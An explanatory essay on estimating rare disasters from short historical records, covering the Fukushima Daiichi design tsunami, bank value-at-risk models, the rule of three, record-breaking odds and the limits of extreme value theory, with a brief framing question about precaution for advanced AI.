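# Estimating Catastrophic Risk from the Historical Record: Tsunami Design, Value at Risk and AI

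## How past events are turned into estimates of rare disasters

People who plan for rare disasters usually start from disasters that have already happened. A river authority studies a century of flood levels before deciding how high to build a levee, and a bank studies several years of daily prices before deciding how much money to hold against losses. The past events used to make an estimate are its *record*, and the period the record covers is its *window*. The window may be several centuries for tsunamis on a coast where people kept chronicles, or two or three years for the price of a newly invented security. In both cases, the planner wants to know about events larger than most of those in the record, and quite possibly larger than any of them.

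On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The plant lost electrical power, which stopped the cooling of three reactors, and their fuel melted. In its 2015 report on the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the waves were much higher than the designers had assumed, and that the designers had relied mainly on historical records.

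In the financial case, banks ran up heavy losses from mid-2007, many of them on securities they held for trading, and by early 2009 their shares had lost almost 60% of their value, according to Haldane's *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009). The Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, conceded in *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) that its existing rules for trading losses, dating from 1996, had missed some key risks.

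No comparable catastrophe involving artificial intelligence is on record, but companies and governments already have to decide how much precaution to take with advanced AI systems. The question is whether the lesson of the plant and the banks applies to AI and, if past events cannot provide an estimate, what other evidence could be used.

### From a record to a number

For a nuclear plant, the estimate goes into the *design basis*, the set of conditions that regulations require the plant to withstand. In the simplest method, engineers take the worst earthquake or flood known near the site, add a margin, and build for that. Alternatively, they choose a yearly probability they are willing to tolerate and use the record to estimate the size of an event with that probability.

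The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, first proposed in 1967 by the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, required designers to consider the most severe natural events historically reported for the site and its surroundings. Designers also had to add a margin for the limited accuracy, quantity and time span of the data, but the criterion gives no figure for it. The British regulator starts from a frequency instead. FNC (2020), a report on external hazards, explains that the design basis for natural hazards is an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Nobody has 10,000 years of instrument readings, so the size of that event has to be estimated with a model that extrapolates from a much shorter record. According to FNC, the regulator stops at that frequency because attempts to describe rarer events had produced results that could distort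 the picture of risk and unbalance the design.

*Value at risk*, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set time with a set probability, such as 99% over one day. A bank can estimate it by applying the price changes from each day in a chosen past period to its current holdings, then finding the loss that would be exceeded on only 1% of those days. Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, traces the method's rise to the stock market crash of October 1987. Two years later, the chairman of JP Morgan asked for a single daily report on how much the bank could lose if the next day was relatively bad.

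A bank's 99% one-day VaR is the loss on only a relatively bad day. With about 250 trading days in a year, the bank should expect to lose more than that two or three times a year, and VaR does not measure how much more.

### Return period, tail, stationarity and stress test

The *return period* of an event is the average time between events of at least that size. *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, an explainer by the US Geological Survey, defines a "100-year flood" as one with a 1 in 100 chance of happening every year, whatever happened the year before, though many people take the phrase to mean a flood that comes once a century. A thousand years of measurements should contain about ten 100-year floods, some 15 years apart or less and others 150 years apart or more. Small yearly chances add up, so a house on land that the 100-year flood would cover has a 26% chance of at least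 one flood over a 30-year mortgage. By the same arithmetic, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4% chance of experiencing a 1,000-year event.

The *tail* of a probability distribution is the part that holds the rare and extreme outcomes. Suppose a commuter's train usually takes between 28 and 35 minutes, but takes four hours on the rare evening when a tree falls on the line. That four-hour journey is in the tail. A month of commuting may well include no such evening, in which case she could estimate her average journey time well from that month's journeys but would have no idea of the worst case. Statisticians call a tail fat when extreme outcomes happen more often than they would under a bell curve.

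*Stationarity* is the assumption that the process producing the events does not change over time. A family that budgets for heating by averaging its last ten winter bills makes this assumption, which fails if they move to a draughtier house. USGS lists paved ground, new dams and shifts in climate among the reasons why the size of a river's 100-year flood may change. Without stationarity, a longer window of data can even make an estimate worse, since the extra years may reflect conditions that no longer hold.

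A *stress test*, by contrast, doesn't require a precise probability. The family works out whether it could still pay the mortgage if one of them lost a job and the boiler failed in the same month. Banks do the same for a fall in share prices or a recession. The method can still depend on the historical record, because someone has to choose the scenario, and people tend to choose from what they remember. Haldane thought that even the tests British authorities had required before the crisis were influenced too much by the calm years that preceded them.

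### Three uses of a record

Much of the argument over records comes from running together three different jobs that they do.

The most straightforward use of past events is as evidence of how often they happen. USGS puts the 10-year flood on the Embarras River in Illinois at roughly 31,100 cubic feet of water per second. Over 98 years of measurements, the gaps between floods above that level ran from 4 to 28 years and averaged about ten, so there were enough floods to estimate their frequency by counting. Only about one 100-year flood would be expected in the same period, so hydrologists fit a curve to each year's highest flow and use it to estimate the size of the rarer flood. The resulting estimate has a wide margin of error. On the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS gives the flow of the 100-year flood as between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second, with 90% confidence, although that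 range corresponds to a difference of only a little over two feet in the height of the river.

The historical record can also be used to check a model built mainly from other information. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Tsunami prediction method for earthquakes with characterized source faults* (2017), an official Japanese guide, starts with a fault under the sea. The modeller sets the fault's position, area and the distance it slips, then computes how the sea floor moves and the wave that follows. Where data on past tsunamis exist, the modeller compares them with the model's results and revises the modelled fault if the two disagree. Banks similarly compare each day's profit or loss with the VaR figure from their model, a check that the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* calls backtesting. These checks are good at exposing a bad model but are much weaker evidence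 that a model is sound, because a model that reproduces ten ordinary tsunamis can still be badly wrong about an extreme one.

Finally, planners can assume that no event can be larger than the largest on record. Hardly anyone defends this assumption explicitly. According to the IAEA, the common international practice in the 1960s was to take the strongest earthquake on record in the region, raise its magnitude or intensity, and assume that it would strike at the closest possible point to the site. Engineers added the increase partly because they knew that a short period of observation might not include the largest earthquake the region could produce. But they still started from the recorded maximum, and a margin of fixed size protects only against events slightly worse than that maximum.

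*Anchoring* here means using the record as a ceiling, either explicitly or, less visibly, by letting the data window determine the tail of the estimated distribution. A VaR model has no stated maximum loss, but if its window covers only quiet years, the estimated tail will include only modest losses, much as if someone had set a limit. Haldane's speech gives an example. British banks had to simulate a 1-in-25-year recession. In 2007, the worst growth outcome of the preceding 25 years was a contraction of 1.4%. Over the much longer history that Haldane examined, the average 1-in-25-year outcome was a contraction of 3.8%, which the shorter window left out without anyone having to rule it out.

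Psychologists use "anchoring" differently, to mean that people's estimates stay too close to a number they started from. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in groups that saw 10 and 45% in groups that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

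Anchoring can affect experts too, though sometimes only slightly. Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, surveyed 12,041 researchers about papers they had cited. Some respondents first had to say whether a paper's quality score was above or below the random access code for their questionnaire, and the code had a small but statistically significant effect on their ratings. An earlier survey, in which respondents only typed in the code, found no such effect.

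In these experiments the number is irrelevant to the question, so the sensible response is to ignore it. A tsunami catalogue, by contrast, is good evidence about small and medium waves, and an engineer would be worse off without it. The two kinds of anchoring may well occur together. Tversky and Kahneman attributed their effect to people adjusting too little from a starting point, and an engineer who adds a small margin to the largest recorded wave could be doing the same. But a program that calculates VaR from a short window of past data anchors in the sense meant here even if nobody makes an error of judgement when it runs.

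### Unrecorded and impossible events

An event may be missing from the record for several reasons, but anchoring depends on treating its absence as proof that it cannot happen. The event may be too rare to appear in the period measured, as a 1,000-year flood usually is for a century of measurements. It may have happened without leaving a usable trace. Even in Japan, which has unusually good tsunami records, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion says that some past tsunamis have unclear records and others have none. On its map of waves since 1896, it warns that planners may underestimate any type of tsunami that has not occurred in the last 100 years. Conditions may also have changed, making an unprecedented event possible. Or the event may be impossible, which is the only case in which its absence justifies a ceiling.

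At Fukushima Daiichi, the designers had no historical tsunami levels for the site itself and no evidence of earthquakes directly offshore. The IAEA found that they treated this lack of data as support for the flood level they adopted, 3.1 metres.

A record with no events in it is still evidence, but how much depends on how often the event was expected. Twenty years without an event mean that an estimate of about one a year is almost certainly wrong, but they are almost no evidence for or against an estimate of one in a thousand years. People seem to be poor at telling these cases apart. Haldane borrows the term "disaster myopia" for people's tendency to lower their estimate of the chance of a disaster as the last one recedes, and to treat that chance as zero once it falls below some threshold.

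Arguing that an event cannot happen therefore requires a reason from outside the record. An event is *physically possible* at a place if the laws of nature and the make-up of the place allow it, whether or not anyone has seen it there. The size of an earthquake depends on the area of fault that breaks and on how far it slips, so geologists can study how much of a fault could break even if no such break has been recorded. Evidence from similar places also helps. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, in geological settings that the IAEA considers similar to Japan's. But estimates of physical limits usually depend partly on past events too. The Japanese guide notes that no known giant earthquake has had an average slip much above 10 metres. This is useful to modellers, but it also comes from a record of past earthquakes, drawn from a wider area.

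A loss is *economically possible* if current contracts, debts and prices allow it, whether or not it has ever occurred. Someone who buys a bond with savings can lose only the purchase price, while someone who sells insurance against a market crash can lose many times the premium. House prices can fall across a whole country at once even if, in living memory, they have only fallen one region at a time. These limits change whenever people sign new contracts, unlike the limits that faults place on earthquakes. By Haldane's figures, banks' balance sheets more than tripled between October 1998 and June 2007, and borrowing paid for much of the growth. The same fall in prices could therefore do far more damage in 2007 than in 1998, but a record of past prices alone would not show the difference.

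## What a short record can and cannot show about larger events

### The chance of missing an event altogether

A T-year event has a 1/T chance of happening each year, so the chance that it doesn't happen in n independent years is (1 − 1/T)ⁿ. If many separate coasts had complete 400-year records, about two in three of those records would contain no 1,000-year tsunami, because 0.999⁴⁰⁰ is about 0.67. Similarly, the chance that ten years of market data contain no 25-year crash is 0.66.

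The chance that a record contains an event of a given size depends almost entirely on the ratio of the record's length to the event's return period. A record as long as the return period has about a 37% chance of containing no such event. To have a 95% chance of containing at least one, the record has to be about three times as long as the return period.

### What an empty record rules out

A planner usually has the opposite problem of knowing the record but not the return period. If the yearly probability of an event is p, the chance of n years with no event is (1 − p)ⁿ, and a statistician can reject any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the *rule of three*, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended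 to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above about 1 in 100.

By the same rule, a 400-year record with no such event rules out only rates above about 1 in 133 years. Supporting a rate as low as 1 in 10,000 years, the frequency the British nuclear regulator uses, would require a record of about 30,000 years with no such event.

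A record with no events also provides little evidence for choosing between two low estimates of an event's rate. The probability of 400 years without an event is 0.67 if the event occurs on average once in 1,000 years, and 0.96 if it occurs once in 10,000. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should be only 59% confident in the lower one after seeing such a record.

The rule of three gives an upper limit, but planners often want a best estimate. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed one, the *rule of succession*, which puts the probability of an event in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s events in n trials. For 400 years without an event, this gives 1 in 402, a third of the rule-of-three limit but about 25 times the regulator's 1 in 10,000. Laplace's formula assumes that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before anyone looked at the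 data. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption meant to be neutral, gives 1 in 802 for the same 400 years. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such neutral assumptions can give conflicting advice, and recommends building what is known about the event into the starting assumption.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that using the upper limit everywhere, to be safe, compounds the pessimism when analysts combine several limits. If two independent valves have each worked in all of 300 tests, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 100 for each one's failure rate, and multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000 for both failing together. But on Laplace's assumption, the chance that the joint rate is at least that high is below 1%, not 5%. This would skew a comparison between a design with two valves and a design with one.

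### The odds of exceeding the largest past event

If the same process produces the values in an m-year record and in the next n years, and each year is independent, the largest value in all m + n years is equally likely to fall in any one of them. The chance that it falls in the next n years is n/(m + n), which is one half when that period is as long as the record. For a 400-year record and a plant that runs for 40 years, the chance is 40/440, or about 9%.

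In *Recurrence of Extreme Observations*, Wilks proved that this result does not depend on the shape of the distribution, provided that exact ties are impossible. He also showed that an observer has to wait 19 times the length of the original record to have a 95% chance of seeing a value above the old maximum, and that the average wait is infinite. The formula describes records in general, so an engineer with independent reasons to think that the largest event on a particular record was unusually large or small should adjust the odds.

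By the same reasoning, the tenth year of a series has a 1 in 10 chance of being the highest so far, and the expected number of new highs in 65 years is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/65, or 4.76. In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, Glick checked this against 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver. He counted new highs and new lows for each calendar month, reading the years both forwards and backwards, and found an average of 4.77.

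Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, uses the term *Lucretius problem* for the assumption that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. In a passage from his book *Antifragile*, reproduced in Farnam Street's *The Lucretius Problem*, he recalls the Roman poet's remark that a fool believes the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest in the world. Taleb adds that the worst past event was itself worse than anything before it.

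Taleb connects the mistake with fat tails. A post at Econlib (2018) objected that seeing the mistake takes no statistics, because either the worst event ever has already happened or something worse is coming. The logic is correct, and Wilks's formula gives the odds, also without any assumption about tails. But neither shows how much worse the next maximum will be, which someone building a wall needs to know and which depends heavily on the tail.

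### How the largest event grows with the window

Earthquakes follow the *Gutenberg-Richter law*, under which they become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The exact factor varies by region and depends on the b-value, which is 1 when the factor is ten. Magnitude is logarithmic, so a one-unit increase corresponds to about 32 times the *seismic moment*, a measure of size that combines the area of the fault that broke with how far it slipped.

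The table compares two invented examples. The first is a river whose yearly peak flow follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The second is a region that has an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more every ten years on average.

| Return period | Peak flow of the river | Earthquake magnitude | Seismic moment (magnitude 7 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 126 | 7 | 1 |
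| 100 years | 147 | 8 | 32 |
| 1,000 years | 162 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 years | 174 | 10 | 32,000 |

On the river, a century of data and a modest margin would cover nearly everything, because the 10,000-year flood is only 18% above the 100-year flood. Each tenfold increase in the time window adds less than the one before, which is characteristic of a *thin tail*. Seismic moment has a *power-law tail*, in which multiplying the size of the event by a fixed number always divides its frequency by another fixed number. Each tenfold increase in the window multiplies the largest expected moment by 32, however long the window already is. Adding an 18% margin to the moment of the 100-year earthquake would therefore provide almost no extra protection.

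With power laws, even the average is hard to learn from a record, because rare events contribute so much to it. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives the example of a distribution matching the "80/20" rule, in which 92% of observations fall below the true mean. If the tail is heavy enough, the mean is infinite, and the average of the observations tends to keep rising as more are added. The Gutenberg-Richter law in its simplest form has a tail this heavy. It can't hold for earthquakes of every size, because the Earth has finite energy to release, and the magnitude 10 earthquake in the last row may well be impossible. Above some magnitude, the frequency must fall faster than the law predicts, but a catalogue of past earthquakes is very bad at showing where.

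### Why a catalogue cannot fix the maximum magnitude

Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011), in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude*, studied a version of the law that stops at some maximum magnitude, and asked what a catalogue could reveal about that maximum. They found that, at any level of confidence, the range of plausible maxima has some chance of extending to infinity. A Bayesian calculation, which starts with a spread of possible maxima and updates it on the data, also fails, because the updated weights add up to infinity and so cannot be probabilities. An analyst can avoid this by imposing a ceiling at the start, but the answer then depends heavily on the ceiling, and Holschneider and his colleagues call the resulting intervals "essentially meaningless".

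The underlying reason is a shortage of large events. Suppose a region has had ten earthquakes above magnitude 8 and none above 9, and someone proposes that 9 is the limit. If there were no limit and the b-value were 1, each of the ten would still have had a 90% chance of staying below 9. The chance that all ten would is 0.9^10, or 35%, so this catalogue would be unsurprising with or without a limit. It would take 29 such earthquakes, all below 9, to bring the chance under 5%. *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?* (Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues, 2014) uses a stricter threshold, a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 of accepting a limit that is too low, which requires about 90.

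Japan has perhaps the best catalogue of large earthquakes in the world. The version covering 684 to 2012 contains 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, the largest of which was the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011. If magnitudes had no upper limit, then with the local b-value of 0.92, about 1 in 69 of these earthquakes should exceed magnitude 9, and the chance that none of the 180 would do so is about 7%. No one can therefore use this catalogue to set any finite upper limit on the magnitude of Japanese earthquakes with more than 93% confidence, even though an infinite earthquake is physically absurd.

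Regions with fewer earthquakes need longer records. For the zones around Switzerland's nuclear plants, the same team calculated how many years a complete earthquake catalogue would have to cover to distinguish the lowest maximum magnitude that experts had proposed from no maximum at all, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The required length ranged from 327 years in the central Alps to 3,138 years in eastern France.

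Pooling earthquake data from the whole world helps only a little. *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (2019) is about the *corner magnitude*, around which the frequency of earthquakes starts to fall much faster than the Gutenberg-Richter law predicts. Global data from 1977 to the end of 2017 were compatible with any corner magnitude from 9.1 to 10.8. A slightly shorter record gave no upper bound, and a single magnitude 9.5 earthquake by 2047 would remove the bound again.

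Catalogues are more useful for showing that a proposed maximum is too low. In *Tohoku earthquake*, Kagan and Jackson (2011) analysed the arc from Japan to Kamchatka using only earthquakes from 1977 to 2010. The data were consistent with an infinite maximum but ruled out a corner magnitude below about 8.2. Japan's official hazard map had put the maximum for the area of the 2011 earthquake at around 7.7, so a simple statistical test would have exposed the error beforehand.

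Kagan and Jackson used the movement of tectonic plates to estimate the upper end. The plates build up strain at a measurable rate, and earthquakes have to release most of it. In their calculation, this requires a corner magnitude of 9.0 to 9.7 in every major subduction zone (where one plate slides beneath another). However, changing one input, such as the width of the fault zone, by a factor of two changes the result by about 0.6 of a magnitude, and earlier versions with different inputs gave 8.5 to 8.7. Holschneider and colleagues add that satellite measurements of ground movement cover much the same years as the catalogue and so provide little independent information. They are more hopeful about geological evidence from much longer periods.

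Some researchers still estimate a maximum statistically. Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology*, did so for the earthquakes that gas extraction causes in the Dutch province of Groningen, and also calculated upper confidence bounds. Holschneider's group accepts that such estimates may be good enough where users can tolerate a fairly large chance of error. It objects mainly to using them for nuclear plants and other sites where that chance of error is unacceptable.

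A more modest alternative is to estimate the largest earthquake in a stated period. *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals* (2009) proposed this for Japan because estimates of the absolute maximum were unstable. Zöller, Holschneider and Hainzl (2013), in *The Maximum Earthquake Magnitude in a Time Horizon*, applied a similar approach to Japanese data that stopped 50 years before the 2011 earthquake. They estimated a 12% chance of a magnitude 9 or larger in those 50 years, or 8% after removing aftershocks and other clustered events. They don't claim to have forecast the earthquake, because they chose the period and the confidence level knowing what had happened.

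The approach works because the rarest, largest earthquakes hardly matter over a few decades. They matter more as the required confidence rises. The magnitude with a 95% chance of not being exceeded in 50 years is roughly that of the 1,000-year earthquake. But a plant designed for a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of exceedance needs a 99.6% chance of getting through 40 years without one, and at that level the estimate again depends on earthquakes that the catalogue is unlikely to contain.

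### Extreme value theory and its assumptions

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with this kind of extrapolation. Its central theorem concerns the largest value in each of many blocks of data, such as the highest flood of each year. As the blocks get longer, the distribution of these maxima, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three families, if it converges at all. Krug's *Records in a changing world* lists them: Gumbel for tails that fall off roughly exponentially or faster, Fréchet for power laws, and Weibull for quantities with a fixed upper limit. A curve from one of these families, fitted to a century of yearly floods, gives probabilities for floods larger than any yet recorded.

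The extrapolation assumes that the process is stationary, that the maxima are nearly independent, and that the blocks are long enough for the theorem to be a good approximation. The most troublesome assumption is that the tail has the same form beyond the data as within it. If two neighbouring faults have always broken separately but could break together, a curve fitted to the separate earthquakes may give a badly wrong estimate for the joint one.

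Even when all of these assumptions hold, small errors in the fit grow as it is extrapolated further. Suppose the 100-year loss is 10 million dollars and the tail is a power law. The 10,000-year loss is about 46 million dollars if the exponent is 3, and 100 million if it is 2. An analyst who estimates the exponent from ten extreme observations has a standard error of about a third of the estimate, and so would have trouble telling 2 from 3. Zöller and colleagues similarly object that fitting yearly maxima wastes the information in smaller events and becomes unstable when data are sparse. Their own method uses every earthquake above a threshold, but they have to assume that the Gutenberg-Richter law holds over the whole range.

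Although Taleb scorns conventional statistics, he also extrapolates in this way. He considers an estimate based on the tail exponent more reliable, "or at least less unreliable", than a direct average of the observations. Where no reliable estimate is possible, he advises avoiding the exposure or capping the possible loss.

### A longer window may describe a different world

More data would reduce all of these problems. For earthquakes, it is usually right to use the longest record available, because plates move at nearly the same speed for many thousands of years. According to Zöller and colleagues, a historical catalogue with some 20 moderate to large earthquakes carries more information about future large ones than an instrumental catalogue with thousands of earthquakes but only one or two big ones. The main drawback is that historical records are less reliable, since early chroniclers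 missed some earthquakes and nobody measured the magnitudes of those they described.

Flood and market risks can change quickly, so older records may not reflect current risk. Suppose a river had a damaging flood once a century on average until 50 years ago, when building upstream doubled the rate. A 400-year record would contain 4.5 floods on average, which suggests a return period of 89 years when the true figure is now 50. An engineer could use only the data since the building work, but those 50 years have a 36% chance of containing no flood. Dropping the older data removes the bias but makes the estimate much noisier.

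Changes of this kind also make the formula for the odds of exceeding the past maximum unreliable. Glick notes that athletes set new bests far more often than the formula predicts, because training and recruitment have improved. Krug calculated the odds for a process whose average stays constant while its spread grows. If the tail is a power law with an exponent of 2 and the spread grows in proportion to time, the chance of a new maximum in the hundredth year is about 3%, compared with 1% for a stationary process.

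Statisticians can turn this into a test, since ten or more new highs in a series of 100 would happen less than 5% of the time if nothing were changing. But such tests need a lot of data, and rare events provide little. On the imaginary river, the chance of exactly one flood in the last 50 years is 37% at the new rate and 31% at the old one, so a single flood would be almost no evidence of whether the rate had doubled. The engineer would learn more from a map of the new buildings. Banks face the same choice, but their conditions change much faster, and whether they chose too short a window before 2007 is still in dispute.

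## How the design tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi was set

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied to build Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s, Japan had no guideline for choosing a design tsunami. TEPCO used 3.122 metres, the highest level the sea reached at Onahama Port, about 50 km south of the site, during the tsunami of May 1960. A magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile had caused that tsunami. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, remark that even today nobody could estimate a flood to the nearest millimetre.

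TEPCO measured heights from the port's reference level, which is about 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. The tsunami accounted for 2.2 metres of the 3.122, and the tide for the rest. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the average high tide at the port is about 1.5 metres, so the same tsunami would have reached 3.7 metres at an average high tide. TEPCO used 3.7 metres for some later reactors at Fukushima Daini, its neighbouring plant, but kept 3.122 metres for all six reactors at Daiichi.

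TEPCO's earthquake data for the area went back about 400 years and included no large earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench facing the plant. Farther north, in Iwate and Miyagi, tsunamis had been up to 38 metres high. The IAEA found that TEPCO's designers left out the margin that engineers elsewhere usually added for events larger than any on record.

The low figure also affected how high TEPCO built the plant. The site was a coastal bluff 30 to 35 metres high, and TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of soil and rock over a large area. It put the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres, those of Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres, and the seawater pumps at 4 metres. The IAEA considers the main reason for digging down to be the lower cost of pumping cooling water up from the sea. It also gave the reactor buildings a firmer foundation and made it easier to bring in heavy equipment by sea. TEPCO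 could accept the lower site because the historical records suggested it was not at risk of flooding. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 were almost 7 metres above the design tsunami, which must have looked like a generous margin.

Regulators never required TEPCO to revisit the figure, and the company did not reassess it between 1966 and 2002. The design tsunami in the plant's licence was still 3.122 metres on the day of the accident.

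### The 2002 method, step by step

In 1993, an earthquake off Hokkaido sent a tsunami over the island of Okushiri. Towns there had built a 4.5-metre seawall after a tsunami in 1983, but the new flood was 11 metres high in places. Government agencies responded with a guide that told planners to consider the largest tsunami they could conceive of as well as the largest on record. According to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Present State of Approaches for Ensuring Safety against Tsunami*, no standard method existed for nuclear plants, so the society set up a subcommittee in 1999 to write one. The method was therefore meant to avoid relying on the historical maximum alone.

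The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) starts with a literature search for the historical tsunamis that affected the site most. Engineers collect the *run-up* heights of each tsunami, the highest points the water reached on land. For tsunamis before 1896, researchers had to infer these heights from old documents, and engineers may discard any heights that seem too unreliable.

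The engineers then look for an earthquake that would explain those heights. They represent the fault as a rectangle that slips by the same amount everywhere, described by nine numbers that include its position, depth, length, width, angle and amount of slip. A computer calculates the resulting tsunami, and the engineers divide the recorded height by the calculated height at each place with a record. The geometric mean of these ratios should be between 0.95 and 1.05, and their geometric standard deviation should be below 1.45. If a model is right on average but the standard deviation is close to that limit, the recorded height will be more than 45% above the calculated height at about one place in six, assuming the ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

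For future earthquakes, the method divides the sea floor along the Japan Trench and the southern Kuril Trench into eight regions and gives each a maximum magnitude "on the scale of the maximum historical earthquake" there. The maximum for the region off Fukushima is 7.9, the size of an earthquake in 1938. The maximums for the other seven regions range from 7.7 to 8.6. The engineers scale a region's fault model to match its maximum magnitude.

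The engineers then do what the society calls a parametric study. Nobody knows exactly where the next earthquake will start or at what angle the fault will slip, so they run many simulations, varying the fault's position, depth, compass direction and dip, and the direction in which it slips. If there are enough past earthquakes to calculate a standard deviation for one of these quantities, they can use that as the range. They vary the most important quantities first, then take the case that is worst for the site and vary the minor ones.

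The highest water level from all these simulations becomes the design tsunami, and the engineers add the average high tide. They also look for the lowest level, because a retreating sea could leave the cooling-water intakes dry.

The design tsunami then has to pass two checks. At the site, it has to be higher than every historical tsunami, as recalculated by computer. Along the nearby coast, the highest simulated levels have to exceed every recorded run-up height.

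The society found that the method's design heights were on average twice those of the largest recorded tsunamis, because engineers keep the worst of many simulations. The method's treatment of the waves also seems to have been sound. The IAEA concluded that it could produce cautious heights if engineers assumed the right earthquake, and TEPCO's trial calculations in 2008 produced water levels above ground level at the plant once the company assumed a large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima.

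### Where the record became a ceiling

The society explicitly stated its main assumption, that along coasts where earthquakes recur on the plate boundary, such as Japan's Pacific side, the largest earthquake and tsunami in each region "would have already occurred". It assumed the same of Chile and of Cascadia, off the west coast of North America. Under one passage, the maximum magnitude should be equal to or greater than that of the historical earthquake, so the rules allowed an engineer to choose a larger one. But the method's table listed the historical values, and according to the IAEA, the guidelines fixed the earthquake sources and plant owners were expected to use only those.

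The list of quantities to vary did not include magnitude, but the society wrote that the parametric study covered uncertainty in magnitude indirectly. This is reasonable for small errors, since moving a fault to its worst position can raise the water as much as making the earthquake slightly larger. It leaves open how large an error the study could cover.

Two shortcut formulas in the same document give a rough answer. The first estimates a tsunami's height at a given distance from the earthquake, and that height increases tenfold with each unit of magnitude. The second estimates the highest local average height along the coast, which increases by a factor of about 3.2 with each unit. Doubling the historical height, as the method did on average, therefore compensates for underestimating the magnitude by 0.3 under the first formula, or by 0.6 under the second. The maximum magnitude assumed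 for the region off Fukushima turned out to be 1.1 too low.

On Japan's Pacific coast, the second formula is log H = 0.5M − 3.3, where H is the height in metres and M is the magnitude. It gives 5.0 metres for magnitude 8 and 15.8 metres for magnitude 9. The society recommended the formulas only for deciding which tsunamis to simulate in full, because they ignore the depth of the sea and the shape of the coast. The two results are close to the plant's later design height and the height of the 2011 flood, respectively, but this is partly luck. Still, a simple calculation would have shown how much the estimated height depended on the magnitude.

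Dividing the trench into regions lowered the assumed maximum magnitudes further. Suppose that earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 or more happen once a century on average somewhere along eight equally active regions. Each region would average one every 800 years, so a 400-year record for a region would have a 61% chance of containing none. About five of the eight regions would therefore be assigned a maximum below 8.5, although all eight were equally dangerous. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that best practice is to assume the largest known earthquake could happen anywhere along the coast in question. They find it inconceivable that plants so close together had different design earthquakes.

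The regions also limited how much of the fault could break at once. In the society's model of the 1938 earthquake, the fault is 100 km long and 60 km wide. The fault that broke in 2011 was about 500 km long and 200 km wide, nearly 17 times the area. For the Nankai Trough, off south-western Japan, the method required engineers to consider several segments breaking together. Its table for that trough lists an earthquake in 1707 as having moved all four segments. For the Japan Trench, the method left combinations of segments out of the parametric study. The society seems to have allowed for joint breaks only where the historical record included one.

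The check against recorded heights also had a gap, because engineers could leave out any historical tsunami with no recorded run-up heights near the site. This was understandable, since they had nothing to compare the simulation with, but it made the check easiest to pass on the coasts where people knew least about past tsunamis. The other check, at the site itself, needed a fault model for each historical tsunami. The Jogan tsunami of 869 had no settled fault model in 2002, and the IAEA reports that the society did not take it into account.

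### Design heights of 5.7 and 6.1 metres

TEPCO applied the method to Fukushima Daiichi in 2002 and ran 145 simulations, none of which placed an earthquake in the trench directly facing the plant. The highest water level, 5.7 metres, came from an earthquake in the region off Fukushima, where TEPCO rounded the magnitude of the 1938 earthquake up from 7.9 to 8. This level was about 1.8 times the height in the licence, close to the average doubling that the society had reported. The lowest water level, 3.6 metres below the reference level, came from a repeat of the 1960 earthquake in Chile.

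Synolakis and Kânoğlu give the magnitude of TEPCO's design earthquake as about 7.5 instead of 8. The difference may arise because the same earthquake can have different magnitudes on different scales. Both figures are far below the 9.0 of the 2011 earthquake.

A tsunami of the new height would flood the seawater pumps but stay more than 4 metres below the main buildings. TEPCO raised the pumps, although the IAEA could not establish whether it had raised all of them or only their motors. In 2007, TEPCO also checked the plant against tsunami scenarios that two prefectures had drawn up for disaster planning. These gave levels of 4.7 and about 5 metres, and TEPCO took no further measures. In 2009, better data on the sea floor and the tides increased the estimate to 6.1 metres.

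These heights did not replace the one in the licence, which was 3.122 metres. A table in the Japanese government's June 2011 report, reproduced in the American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan*, mistakenly lists the licensed height as 5.7 metres, which was TEPCO's own later assessment.

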